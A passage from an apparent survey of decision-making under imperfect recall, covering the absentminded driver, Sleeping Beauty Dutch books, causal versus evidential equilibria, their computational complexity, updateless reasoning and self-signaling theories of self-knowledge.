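The thirder's answer can seem contradictory because it implies that a rational person can expect to change her mind without learning anything. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) examine a case where this change can be checked using dollar amounts.

A passenger rides in a car that he doesn't control. At each of two intersections the car exits with probability 1/2, and he can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has passed one. Before the ride, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, he thinks that he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3. From the first the car reaches the end with probability 1/4, and from the second with probability 1/2. His probability is now

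2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

He knew for certain that he would come to an intersection, so his arrival there is no news.

Suppose that at the start, and again at every intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so he should refuse it, since buying it loses $5 on average. When he reaches an intersection a moment later, the ticket is worth $33.33, so he should accept it, since he expects to gain $3.33.

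To see whether he is fooling himself, consider the policy of buying a ticket at every intersection:

| Where the ride ends | Probability | Tickets | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| End of the road | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

Buying at both intersections gains him $5 on average. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5, as one bought at the start does. A ticket bought at the second is worth $50 and gains $20, and he gets there half the time, which adds $10. He would like to buy only at the second intersection, but he can't tell which intersection he is at, so the best he can do is buy at both.

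So the right probability is 1/4 for a single ticket bought once per ride and 1/3 for a ticket bought at every visit. The passenger buys 1.5 tickets per ride on average and gains $3.33 on each, which again makes $5. His choices also match the plan he would have made at the start, which was to refuse there and buy at the intersections.

Under Z-consistency, his probability would stay at 1/4 throughout, because the probability of each complete ride never changes. If he used that probability to value each ticket, he would refuse the tickets at the intersections and give up the $5.

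But it does not prevent such shifts in general. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, without absentmindedness, in which a probability that starts at 1/3 is certain to become 1/2. These numbers would fit a road network with three equally likely routes, one with a red sign, one with a blue sign, and one with both. A passenger who sees either sign and can't remember whether she has seen the other gives probability 1/2 to the route with both. The two belief rules agree here because no route passes the same sign twice.

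### What a losing bet says about a belief

Piccione and Rubinstein describe "a sort of 'money pump'" against Z-consistency. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents (0.55 − 0.50) on each bet and accepts. After heads she wins $1.10, but after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. A thirder expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and refuses.

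The halfer has made a bad gamble, but she might still win. A further bet on Sunday makes her loss certain. If it pays $1.60 after tails and costs $1.50 after heads, she will gladly accept it and end up 40 cents down either way. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book, and Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004.

These arguments assume that Beauty judges each bet on its own. She could instead reason that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days, so accepting costs her $2. She would then expect to lose 45 cents and refuse, while still giving heads 1/2. Her choice therefore depends both on her belief and on how each slice takes account of the others. A thirder who reasoned this way would count the extra awakening twice.

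Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows how badly payoffs can mislead. In his game, Beauty is awakened three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. Her total payment depends on how often she presses Right: $200 for never, $300 for once, nothing for twice and $100 for three times. If she believes that her other two choices match each other, and treats them as fixed, she does better by pressing Right now. If both others are Left, pressing Right raises her total from $200 to $300, and if both are Right, it raises her total from nothing to $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

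Beauty's beliefs are not at fault, since everyone agrees that the three days are equally likely. Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads she plays the same game, and after tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty who wrongly thinks that tails has probability 99% would press Left and earn more than one who knows the true odds, but nobody would conclude that her belief was correct.

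Bets are more informative when the choices don't interact. Conitzer calls a game additive if each action adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever Beauty does at other awakenings, and if her actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows. He proves that in such games a thirder who considers only her present action always maximizes her expected payoff as judged before the experiment. A halfer sometimes fails to do so. If Left pays 3 at an awakening after heads and Right pays 2 at each awakening after tails, the halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she chooses Left. But over the whole experiment, always choosing Right averages 2, compared with 1.5 for always choosing Left.

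The proof rests on how much each awakening contributes to the planned payoff. Each of the two awakenings after tails contributes its payoff times the full probability of tails. A thirder weights the awakenings in the same proportion. A halfer divides the probability of tails between the two awakenings and so gives each too little weight.

Conitzer thinks this counts somewhat in favor of 1/3 but does not settle the matter. A halfer could answer that once Beauty is awake, she should maximize her expected payoff given her present beliefs, even if she would have planned otherwise. The result also does not apply to the absentminded driver, because his game is not additive. If he exits at the first intersection, he never reaches the second.

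### Whether the driver's paradox needs the answer 1/3

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that the expected value of a game with absentmindedness is not well defined partway through without further assumptions. The driver's best plan is worth 4/3 at the bar, but 1.6 at an intersection if he weights each intersection by how often he expects to reach it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's account of Grove and Halpern's point, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip at the bar but would refuse it at the first exit.

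The expected payoff increases because counting visits doubles the relative weight of the two outcomes with a positive payoff. Under the plan, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 3/9, gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9. Counting visits changes these probabilities to 3/15, 4/15 and 8/15, so the expected payoff is (4 × 4 + 8 × 1)/15 = 1.6. Z-consistency keeps the original probabilities, so the expected payoff stays at 4/3.

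Using the higher figure, 1.6, can cost him money. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 at every intersection to abandon the trip. Accepting is the better policy, because he would collect 1.5 at the first intersection, while the trip's expected payoff is 4/3. But if he expects to refuse at both intersections, he values the trip at 1.6 and refuses. The passenger did better by counting visits because each ticket added its own gain or loss, whereas accepting this offer ends the trip.

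Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that halfers face no paradox. Adopting Z-consistency alone does not remove it. Under the best plan, Z-consistency gives the driver a probability of 2/3 of being at the first intersection. If he also assumes that the coin he is about to toss will tell him to continue with probability 2/3, he values the plan at 14/9, which is still more than the 4/3 it was worth at the start. If he could reset the probability of continuing for this intersection and any later one, he would lower it to 5/12. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore say that the paradox survives under either rule.

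Schwarz changes the probability of the toss as well. For a halfer, the toss at the first intersection has probability 2/3 of coming out "continue", but half of that probability covers the case where he has already tossed and is now at the second. The three cases therefore have probability 1/3 each: he is at the first intersection and will exit, he is at the first and will continue, or he is at the second. The first case is worth 0. The other two are worth 2 each, because from the second intersection he gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3. The average is 4/3, as it was at the bar. The same method gives every other plan the value it had at the bar, so a driver who treats his choice as applying at every intersection has no reason to change it.

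This view has the same drawback as Lewis's. If the driver learned that he was at the first intersection, he would have to think "continue" and "exit" equally likely, although he knows that his coin favors continuing by two to one. Schwarz points out in *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* that thirders can't match all their beliefs to the known chances either. Suppose a fair coin is tossed on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the first toss landed tails. A halfer gives tails 1/2 for Monday's toss but 3/8 for today's, while a thirder gives tails 1/2 for today's toss but 2/3 for Monday's.

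Schwarz's argument does not cover the driver who cannot randomize, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest there. If he plans always to continue, both rules assign each intersection probability 1/2, so a halfer is as tempted to exit as a thirder. He can resist only by reasoning that if he exits now, he would have exited at the first intersection too. Thirders can use this reasoning about how his choices are connected as easily as halfers can.

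A halfer can also have reason to depart from a plan to toss a coin. Schwarz's later post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, simplifies the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 for anything else. The best plan is then to toss a fair coin at each intersection, which gets the driver home with probability 1/4. Suppose he is a halfer and takes it as fixed that he tosses the coin at the other intersection. He gives probability 3/4 to being at the first intersection, and if he continues from there, the coin at the second has a 1/2 chance of sending him home. He therefore expects continuing now to get him home with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is better than 1/4. (The post gives 1/2 here, but Schwarz's own formula yields 3/8.) A thirder in the same position would expect to get home with probability 1/3 whether he exited or continued, so he could keep to the plan.

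Whatever coin the halfer expects to use, he would do better by his own estimate to exit for certain or to continue for certain. Halfing keeps the value of the plan constant, but it makes the plan harder to follow for a slice that takes the other slices' choices as given. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) finds that each combination of belief rule and theory of choice leads to a different solution to the driver's puzzle.

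## What one time-slice can change and what it must take as given

To decide what to do at an intersection, the driver needs a belief about which intersection it is. He also has to know whether he is choosing a single turn of the steering wheel or a rule that will also apply at the next intersection. In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper with a set of responses, most of which depend on this distinction.

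Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses to the absent-minded driver problem by whether the agent has a planning stage and whether a time-slice can control what later slices do. Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver controls only his present action. Gilboa treats him as two separate agents. Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) lets a slice redirect only later slices that the plan left with nothing to do. Halpern supposes that the driver reconsiders only on his first visit. Lipman describes an approach in which a new rule also governs every later visit.

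| Position | What the driver can change at an intersection | Probability of exiting |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann and colleagues | The present action | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | The action of one of two agents | 1/3 |
| Battigalli | The present action, and actions at points the plan never reaches | 1/3 |
| Halpern | The whole plan, but only on the first visit | 1/3 |
| The approach Lipman describes | The rule for this visit and all later ones | 5/9 |

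Four of the five give the driver the same plan he made at the bar, but they reach it by different reasoning, and in other problems their answers differ.

### Changing only the present action

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann and colleagues reason that a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there, but not what he does at the other one, "where he isn't". He also knows that the same reasoning will persuade him at both. So he needs an action that is best for him now, given that his other slice follows the same rule. The slices can coordinate on something better only at the planning stage.

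Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this approach in their original paper and named the test modified multiself consistency. A strategy passes if no time-slice gains by changing only its present action while all other slices follow the strategy. These include any other slices at the same information set, so a slice that departs from the plan assumes that the others there will not.

The driver's plan to exit with probability 1/3 passes. He believes he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and he expects his twin, if it has to act, to exit with probability 1/3. His two options are then worth

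exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Since he is indifferent, he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is the only exit probability for which that is true. If he planned to exit less often, he would want to exit now, and if he planned to exit more often, he would want to continue.

The check works only with the visit-frequency belief. Under Z-consistency, he would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan.

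Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy passes the test. The driver's case shows why. If he continues with probability p, then at any one visit continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than exiting. He makes 1 + p visits per trip on average, and multiplying the two gives 4 − 6p, the slope of his expected payoff as calculated at the bar. A small change to the rule therefore has the same effect as the corresponding small changes at each visit, added up. At the best plan the slope is zero, so he can't gain by changing what he does at a single visit either.

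The proof relies on the standard assumption that the information sets partition the decision points. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who violates it, because he recognizes the first intersection when he is there but at the second cannot tell which one it is. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption to allow such cases and constructs an example in which the best plan fails the test.

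Aumann and colleagues regard the present-action view as the only correct one and say the alternative attributes a "mysterious psychic process" to the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein call the present-action view plausible but not compulsory. They ask in turn what psychic process would convince the driver that his present choice is a one-off and no evidence of what he will do next, when he knows he will face an identical situation. Their reply seems fair, because Aumann and colleagues themselves insist that the same reasoning will operate at both intersections, yet their view requires the driver to suppose, when he considers departing from the plan, that only one of his slices departs.

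A plan can pass the test and still be worse than another plan. Suppose a driver gets 2 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 4 for reaching the end of the highway. If he always exits, he gets 2, and any intersection he reaches must be the first. Continuing would take him to the second, where his later self would exit and get 0, so he exits at the first. The plan passes, although always continuing would get him 4.

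With these payoffs, a driver who continues with probability p expects 2(1 − p) + 4p². This is lowest at p = 1/4, where it equals 1.75. At an intersection, a driver following that plan would think himself at the first with probability 4/5, and exiting and continuing would both be worth 1.6. So even the worst plan available to him survives every single deviation. He can escape it only if both slices switch to continuing together, and a slice that takes the other's behavior as given has no reason to switch.

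### Separate agents, orders and first visits

Gilboa objects to Piccione and Rubinstein's setup because he thinks no information set should contain two decision points on the same path. His version has no planning stage. Two agents share the driver's payoff, chance decides with equal probability which acts first, and neither controls the other. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to exit with probability 1/3.

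But two agents need not behave alike. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues acts first, so the other takes the second exit and they get 4. Otherwise they get 0. They average 2, whereas the driver can average at most 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point to this equilibrium as evidence that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also doubt that anyone at an intersection thinks of himself as one of two selves who were equally likely to go first. They mainly criticize his claim that the two-agent game is the correct way to formulate the problem. They add that his language rules out by definition the possibility that the driver controls what he does later.

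Battigalli's argument is clearest in a case without absentmindedness. The woman with two possible illnesses plans to take the mild remedy if she has illness 1, and to wait and then take R if she has illness 2. But when the test shows illness 1, she would rather wait and take L. Battigalli asks how she could bring that about, since her evening slice will see nothing unexpected and take R. A colleague making the evening decision for her would also read her waiting as a sign of illness 2.

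If she had instead planned to take the mild remedy in both cases, an evening slice that still had to choose a drug would know that she had dropped the plan. Battigalli therefore lets a slice redirect slices that the plan would never have reached, and he calls a plan constrained time consistent if no such change would do better. The plan to take the mild remedy in both cases fails this test, because with illness 1 she could wait, take L and get 3 instead of 2.

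That same plan can satisfy modified multiself consistency. Suppose that, under the plan, she would toss a fair coin between L and R if she reached the evening without having taken anything. Waiting would then be worth −1.5 with illness 1 and 1 with illness 2, so the morning slice takes the mild remedy either way. Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes his test, and that every plan that passes his test also satisfies modified multiself consistency. Some inferior plans pass his test too. For example, if she plans to wait only with illness 1 and then take L, she averages 2.5 instead of 3, but no permitted change helps her.

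Piccione and Rubinstein accept Battigalli's condition for a team whose members have trouble communicating, but not in general. Someone who cannot pass on a fact may still be able to pass on an instruction, as the woman does when she carries the words "take L" into the evening.

Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, trace the difficulty to the information sets. If the woman can switch to L for illness 1 and keep R for illness 2, the evening slice acts differently at two points that it supposedly cannot tell apart, so the tree no longer describes what she knows. Halpern and Pass think earlier writers concentrated on what the agent should believe and paid too little attention to which strategies it can switch to. Their main definition covers an agent that commits to a strategy at the start, and it excludes such switches. They treat an agent that can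 reconsider later as a separate case.

Halpern's 1997 proposal lets the driver change his whole plan but limits when he can do so. A driver who reviews his strategy assumes that he is at the first intersection. His expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², as it was at the bar, so he again chooses p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would have changed it earlier if he could. But a driver who is content with his plan should also reason from that fact, and it gives him no reason to rule out the second intersection.

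### One rule for every later visit

At the other extreme, only one self occupies the information set, and it expects whatever rule it adopts now to carry over to every later visit. Lipman describes this approach, and the driver reasoned this way when he first became dissatisfied with his plan. The only rule he would then leave unchanged is to exit with probability 5/9, which from the bar is worth about 1.19 instead of 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both this assumption and the present-action view, and think that neither holds universally.

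In their reply to critics, they describe a case in which a slice can clearly control later visits. The driver carries a program that calculates how a rational driver should behave, and he runs it at each intersection. The program then offers him a choice. If he types Y, it carries out its result. If he types N, he erases it and installs another program, which continues with a fixed probability p* at each intersection he reaches.

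A driver can estimate that typing N is better, even though it seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is, since the program already calculates what is rational. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. He now estimates that typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*², which is more for every p* between 0 and 2/3. For example, typing N is worth 1.8 when p* = 1/3.

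The assumption that he typed Y before matters a great deal. A driver who always types N is asked the question only once per trip, at the first intersection, because after that the old program no longer exists. When he is asked, he therefore knows he is at the first intersection, where he does better to type Y. His reasoning is circular, as it was for the driver who cannot randomize, because each answer, taken as a settled habit, gives him a reason to choose the other.

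Only a program that exits with probability 5/9 would always leave him content to type Y. Piccione and Rubinstein add that a test this program fails is easy to devise. One such test lets him change only his present action. If his program exits with probability 5/9, he would value continuing now at 28/13 and exiting at 16/13, so he would want to continue with certainty.

### Causal and evidential equilibria

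Later work connects these positions to two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. A driver who follows this theory and considers exiting now holds his behavior on the other visit fixed, because his present action does not cause it. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that he has taken it. A driver who follows this theory assumes that if he uses a new rule now, he also uses it on every other visit to the same information set.

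*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs each theory with a way of forming beliefs and defines an equilibrium for each pair. In a causal equilibrium, the agent has visit-frequency beliefs and would not gain at any information set it reaches by changing its action on a single visit. This is the same condition as modified multiself consistency.

In an evidential equilibrium, the agent uses generalized double halving (another name for Z-consistency) and would not gain by changing its rule for all visits to any one information set, taking its rules at the others as given. The driver is certain to reach an intersection, so this method gives each complete trip the same probability as at the bar. Any rule p is therefore worth 4p − 3p² to him, and he keeps to 2/3. Z-consistency did not remove the paradox earlier because the driver kept the belief from his old plan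 while he compared new ones. Here his belief changes with the plan he is considering.

Both equilibria can be described using the agent's expected payoff at the planning stage, which is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. An optimal plan is a global maximum of this polynomial. At an evidential equilibrium, the agent cannot raise the payoff by any change to its probabilities at a single information set. At a causal equilibrium, no small shift in the probabilities produces a gain proportional to the size of the shift. Such a point can be a local maximum, but it can also be a minimum, as with the driver who continued with probability 1/4 and expected 1.75.

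Every optimal plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* credits this result to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, and gives a game in which all three differ. The agent chooses among L, C and R at one information set, which it can visit twice, and between X and Y at another, which it can visit once. The payoff is 5 for L, then R, then X; 1 for R on the first visit, then Y; and 0 otherwise.

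- The best plan tosses a fair coin between L and R and then chooses X, for an expected payoff of 5/4.
- Always choosing R and then Y pays 1. This is an evidential equilibrium, because the agent would have to change its rules at both information sets to do better.
- Always choosing C, with X planned for later, pays 0. It is a causal equilibrium, since no single L or R leads to a reward, but an evidential agent would replace C with the coin toss.

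Berker and colleagues note that causal and evidential equilibria coincide without absentmindedness, because the agent never faces the same information set twice. They also note that evidential equilibria and optimal plans coincide if the agent has only one information set. The driver who got stuck at always exiting for a payoff of 2 would therefore switch to always continuing if he reasoned evidentially. The slice that booked the mediocre restaurant and the slice that drove there would stay stuck whether they reasoned causally or evidentially, because they are at different information sets.

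An agent might settle for an equilibrium because the best plan is too hard to find. For a single agent with perfect recall, known algorithms find the best plan in polynomial time. With imperfect recall, just deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, even in trees with one information set and at most three moves on any path. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains the difficulty by showing that finding the best plan is equivalent to maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over sets of probabilities.

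Tewolde and colleagues compare how hard the tasks are when the answer must be correct to many decimal places. Deciding whether a plan can reach a target payoff is NP-complete. Finding an evidential equilibrium is complete for PLS, a class of problems solvable by making improvements until none remains, though this may take exponentially many steps. Finding a causal equilibrium is complete for CLS, which lies within PLS and contains similar searches over continuous quantities. Neither search is NP-hard unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. If a coarser approximation is enough and each information set offers a limited number of actions, known algorithms find both kinds of equilibrium in polynomial time.

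This is of limited help to an agent who wants a good equilibrium, because deciding whether any causal equilibrium reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard, and the same is true for evidential equilibria.

Limiting what a slice can change is also useful in games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) add a policeman to the driver's highway. The driver escapes and gets a payoff of 1 if she takes the first exit while he waits at the end of the road, or if she reaches the end while he waits at the first exit. A camera at the second exit always catches her. If she continues at each exit with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

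For any fixed q this curve is U-shaped in p, so she does best by either always exiting or always continuing. But if she does either, the policeman knows where to wait. The game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies, meaning that for every pair of strategies, at least one player would gain by switching.

Lambert and colleagues extend the present-action test to games with several players and prove that an equilibrium then always exists. In the game between the driver and the policeman, the driver continues with probability about 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. The driver escapes 38% of the time, but would escape 55% of the time if she could change her whole rule to always exiting. The equilibrium exists only because no slice can make that change. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable where a player has more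 control over her future actions.

### Which pairings lead to a sure loss

A halfer can refuse the bets offered at the awakenings in Hitchcock's Dutch book if she assumes that, after tails, she makes the same choice on both days. The Dutch book alone therefore doesn't show that halfers have the wrong belief about the coin.

Frank Arntzenius observed in 2002 that an evidential Beauty would calculate in this way, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that Hitchcock's bets therefore fail against an evidential halfer. They proposed a different Dutch book, in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday and then offers her a bet. It works against some halfers, whether causal or evidential, but not against double halfers. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that thirders who follow causal decision theory and halfers who follow evidential decision theory are both safe from Dutch books when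 Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

The two combinations are safe because both account for the number of awakenings. If Beauty accepts a bet at every awakening, her total gain or loss, seen from Sunday, is proportional to that number. A thirder includes the number of awakenings in her belief, and an evidential reasoner includes it in the payoff. A halfer who reasons causally leaves it out, which makes her vulnerable to Hitchcock's bets.

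In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. An evidential thirder counts the second tails awakening twice, once in her 2/3 credence in tails and again in her payoff, because she expects to choose the same way at both awakenings. Suppose that at each awakening she is offered a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads. She calculates an expected gain of 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30 ≈ 3.3 and accepts. If on Sunday, before the experiment, she also accepted a bet that wins 26 on heads and loses 24 on tails, she loses 4 overall whichever way the coin lands.

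Briggs's result left each side of the Sleeping Beauty debate with a decision theory that protected it from Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers on this basis and argues that causal decision theory does not suit the problem, because it has Beauty suppose she might choose anything on the other day. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) questions the assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected value of her bets. If she instead follows a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, she is safe from Dutch books spread over time as a thirder but not as a halfer.

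In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) challenges the halfer's protection with a case in which halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities, so only the decision theory can be at fault. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's.

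If she wakes in a white room, there are three possibilities. It is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Each has probability 1/3. She receives these offers:

| Bet | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite color |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| In each white or black room | −24 | +9 |
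| Total if she accepts everything | −2 | −2 |

Before the experiment, Beauty has good reason to accept the first bet, because she expects to gain 1 from it. In the white room, a causal Beauty expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 from the second bet and refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that the white and black rooms present her with the same choice, so if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one. That doubles her gain if Tuesday's room is the opposite color. She therefore expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts, but the two bets together guarantee her a loss of 2.

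Conitzer traces the error to a biased sample. Accepting in a black room costs the agent money only if the room is black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. When she wakes in a white room, she can rule out that sequence. She therefore counts what her policy earns in black rooms and ignores what it loses there.

An evidential Beauty could avoid the losing bets by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to a person on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. The bookmaker needs no unfair advantage, since he could be put to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty, and she could know his whole strategy in advance. The argument also works without forgetting. Two psychological twins who share a bank account and cannot communicate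 would accept the same losing bets if each took her own choice as evidence of the other's.

This is a serious objection to evidential decision theory as a general account of how time-slices should consider one another. It does not affect the evidential equilibrium of the previous section, because the definition assumes that a change at one information set leaves the agent's rules at all others unchanged, which is the way out that Conitzer rejects. This assumption makes the formal concept well behaved, but it also weakens the claim that the concept captures what one slice's choice reveals about another's.

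The causal thirder is safe in betting problems of this kind because the bets are additive, and Conitzer showed elsewhere that a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total in additive games. In other games she can still lose for certain. If the highway that pays 2, 0 and 4 charges a toll of 3 for the trip, always exiting brings a sure loss of 1, while always continuing brings a sure gain of 1. Both plans are causal equilibria, so her beliefs and her theory of choice allow the better plan but don't guarantee that she will follow it.

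### Following the plan without asking where one is

The simplest advice to the driver is to carry out the plan he made at the bar and ignore the question of where he is. In the 2009 post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues did not give this advice in their paper of the same title. Dai recommends updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the whole policy that does best as judged from the outset and does not revise that judgment after later observations.

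Dai represents the trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure up to twice, each time with a fresh random input. The payoff is 0 if the first call returns "exit", 4 if the second does, and 1 if neither does. The driver chooses how the procedure responds to inputs in general, so the driver cannot choose for one call alone. The average payoff over all inputs is highest if the procedure exits on a third of them.

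Dai finds the present-action test complicated and unreliable. It can approve several strategies when only one is best, and it rejects both of the driver's plans if he cannot randomize. In that case, the updateless driver continues to the motel. He also types Y when the program offers to replace itself, because no value of p*, judged from the bar, is worth more than 4/3.

An obvious objection, raised in the discussion under the post, is that the theory never uses the probability of being at the first intersection. One participant grants that the theory gives the right decisions but finds it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Another replies that this probability depends on how the driver decides, so he has to decide before he can calculate it.

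A third participant shows what happens if the driver uses the probability anyway and lets it vary with p. His expected payoff becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at a p of about 0.53. This repeats the evidential thirder's mistake. The formula counts the payoff twice for a trip that reaches both intersections, which would be correct for bets offered at every intersection, but the trip has only one payoff. The driver can correct this by evaluating every trip at the first intersection, which he always reaches. His expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

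Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the driver should keep to his plan. Their puzzle is why maximizing expected payoff at the intersection should lead him to deviate from it, and a theory that rules out the calculation does not explain this.

The advice also assumes that a slice can remember the plan or work it out again. Working it out may be computationally hard, and Halpern and Pass point out that even when it is easy, it may not be enough. Suppose L is worth 3 against illness 1 and −6 against illness 2, and R the reverse. The woman has two equally good plans. She can wait only if she has illness 1 and then take L, or wait only if she has illness 2 and then take R. If by evening she has forgotten which plan she chose, recalculating will give her both, and she won't know which drug to take. A prudent woman who foresees this will take the mild remedy in the morning, whichever illness she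 has.

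## Learning who one is from what one did

The woman in the last example forgot which plan she had chosen. The man who drank nothing at last month's party remembers what he did but not why, so he has to judge his willpower by what he did. An agent who foresees such judgments and acts partly to influence them is self-signaling.

### Self-perception, habit and reputation

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. A woman who notices that she is always the first to leave parties may conclude that she doesn't much like them. Bem called this self-perception. It isn't strategic, because she didn't leave early in order to learn something. If she stays until midnight so that she can think of herself as sociable, she is self-signaling.

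Habit is easy to confuse with self-signaling, since in both cases one lapse makes the next more likely. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, each cigarette adds to a stock that makes later cigarettes more tempting, whether or not the smoker remembers smoking it. In self-signaling, a lapse changes the smoker's opinion of himself but not his tastes. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the rational addict would be even less happy if someone took his cigarettes away, whereas a smoker who fails to keep his own rules would welcome it. They add that the addict's stock wears off, so the theory has trouble explaining why people relapse after long periods of forced abstinence. Self-signaling is more compatible with such relapses, because a smoker learns little about his willpower from a year in which he couldn't get cigarettes.

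The audience for an ordinary reputation is other people. An employee who stays late to impress her boss can hope to succeed because the boss never knew her motive. In self-signaling, the audience is a later time-slice of the same person, and an earlier slice did know the motive. A theory of self-signaling therefore has to explain how that knowledge was lost.

### Why the motive has to fade

Bénabou and Tirole's theory requires imperfect recall of past feelings and motives. If a smoker could recall exactly how strong the craving was and how much weight he gave it, he would learn nothing more from knowing whether he gave in.

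*Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001) gives two reasons to think the condition holds. The first is that people in a calm state are bad at recalling intense feelings. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had patients report their pain from moment to moment during a medical procedure and found that the patients' later judgments differed systematically from those reports. George Loewenstein found similar gaps for hunger, exhaustion and craving. People therefore learn less by asking themselves how much they wanted a cigarette yesterday than by asking whether they smoked it.

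The other reason is that memory is self-serving. People remember their successes better than their failures and find ways to blame others for what went wrong. Feelings are the easiest thing to misremember in one's own favor, because nothing can contradict the memory. Circumstances are harder to distort, and one's own actions are hardest of all, since they tend to leave physical traces. Bénabou and Tirole assume only that people remember their actions longer than the feelings behind them.

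This evidence is strongest for pain and craving. It is less clear that someone who gave to charity because her boss was watching will forget that he was there. If she remembers, she can explain the gift without assuming she is generous.

The slice that acts must also know something that later slices don't. According to Bénabou and Tirole, people may not be sure what they will do in a situation until they are in it. They learn how strong their will is when they are tempted, and after the feeling has gone, they can still recover some of that information from what they did.

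### Two selves at once or one after another

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built the first formal model of self-signaling in the 1990s. In simplified notation, a person with disposition θ who chooses action x receives

u(x, θ) + w × Σ v(θ′) P(θ′ | x).

The first term is outcome utility, what she gets from the consequences of the action. The second is diagnostic utility, the pleasure or pain she gets from what the action reveals about her. v(θ′) is how much she would like to have disposition θ′, P(θ′ | x) is the probability she assigns to having it after seeing herself do x, and w is how much she cares about what her actions reveal about her. A person might give to a beggar partly because she would like to be generous and takes the gift as a sign that she is.

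The equation requires her to act on her disposition while being unsure what it is. Bodner and Prelec handle this by dividing the mind into two parts that exist at the same moment. One acts on the disposition, and the other sees only the action and judges from that. Bénabou and Tirole compare the two parts to an ego and a superego.

In their own theory, the one who acts and the one who judges are successive time-slices of the same person, who has only one set of preferences and beliefs at any moment. Self-image then matters because it changes later choices. For example, a smoker cares about self-image because he wants tomorrow's slice to keep trying to quit.

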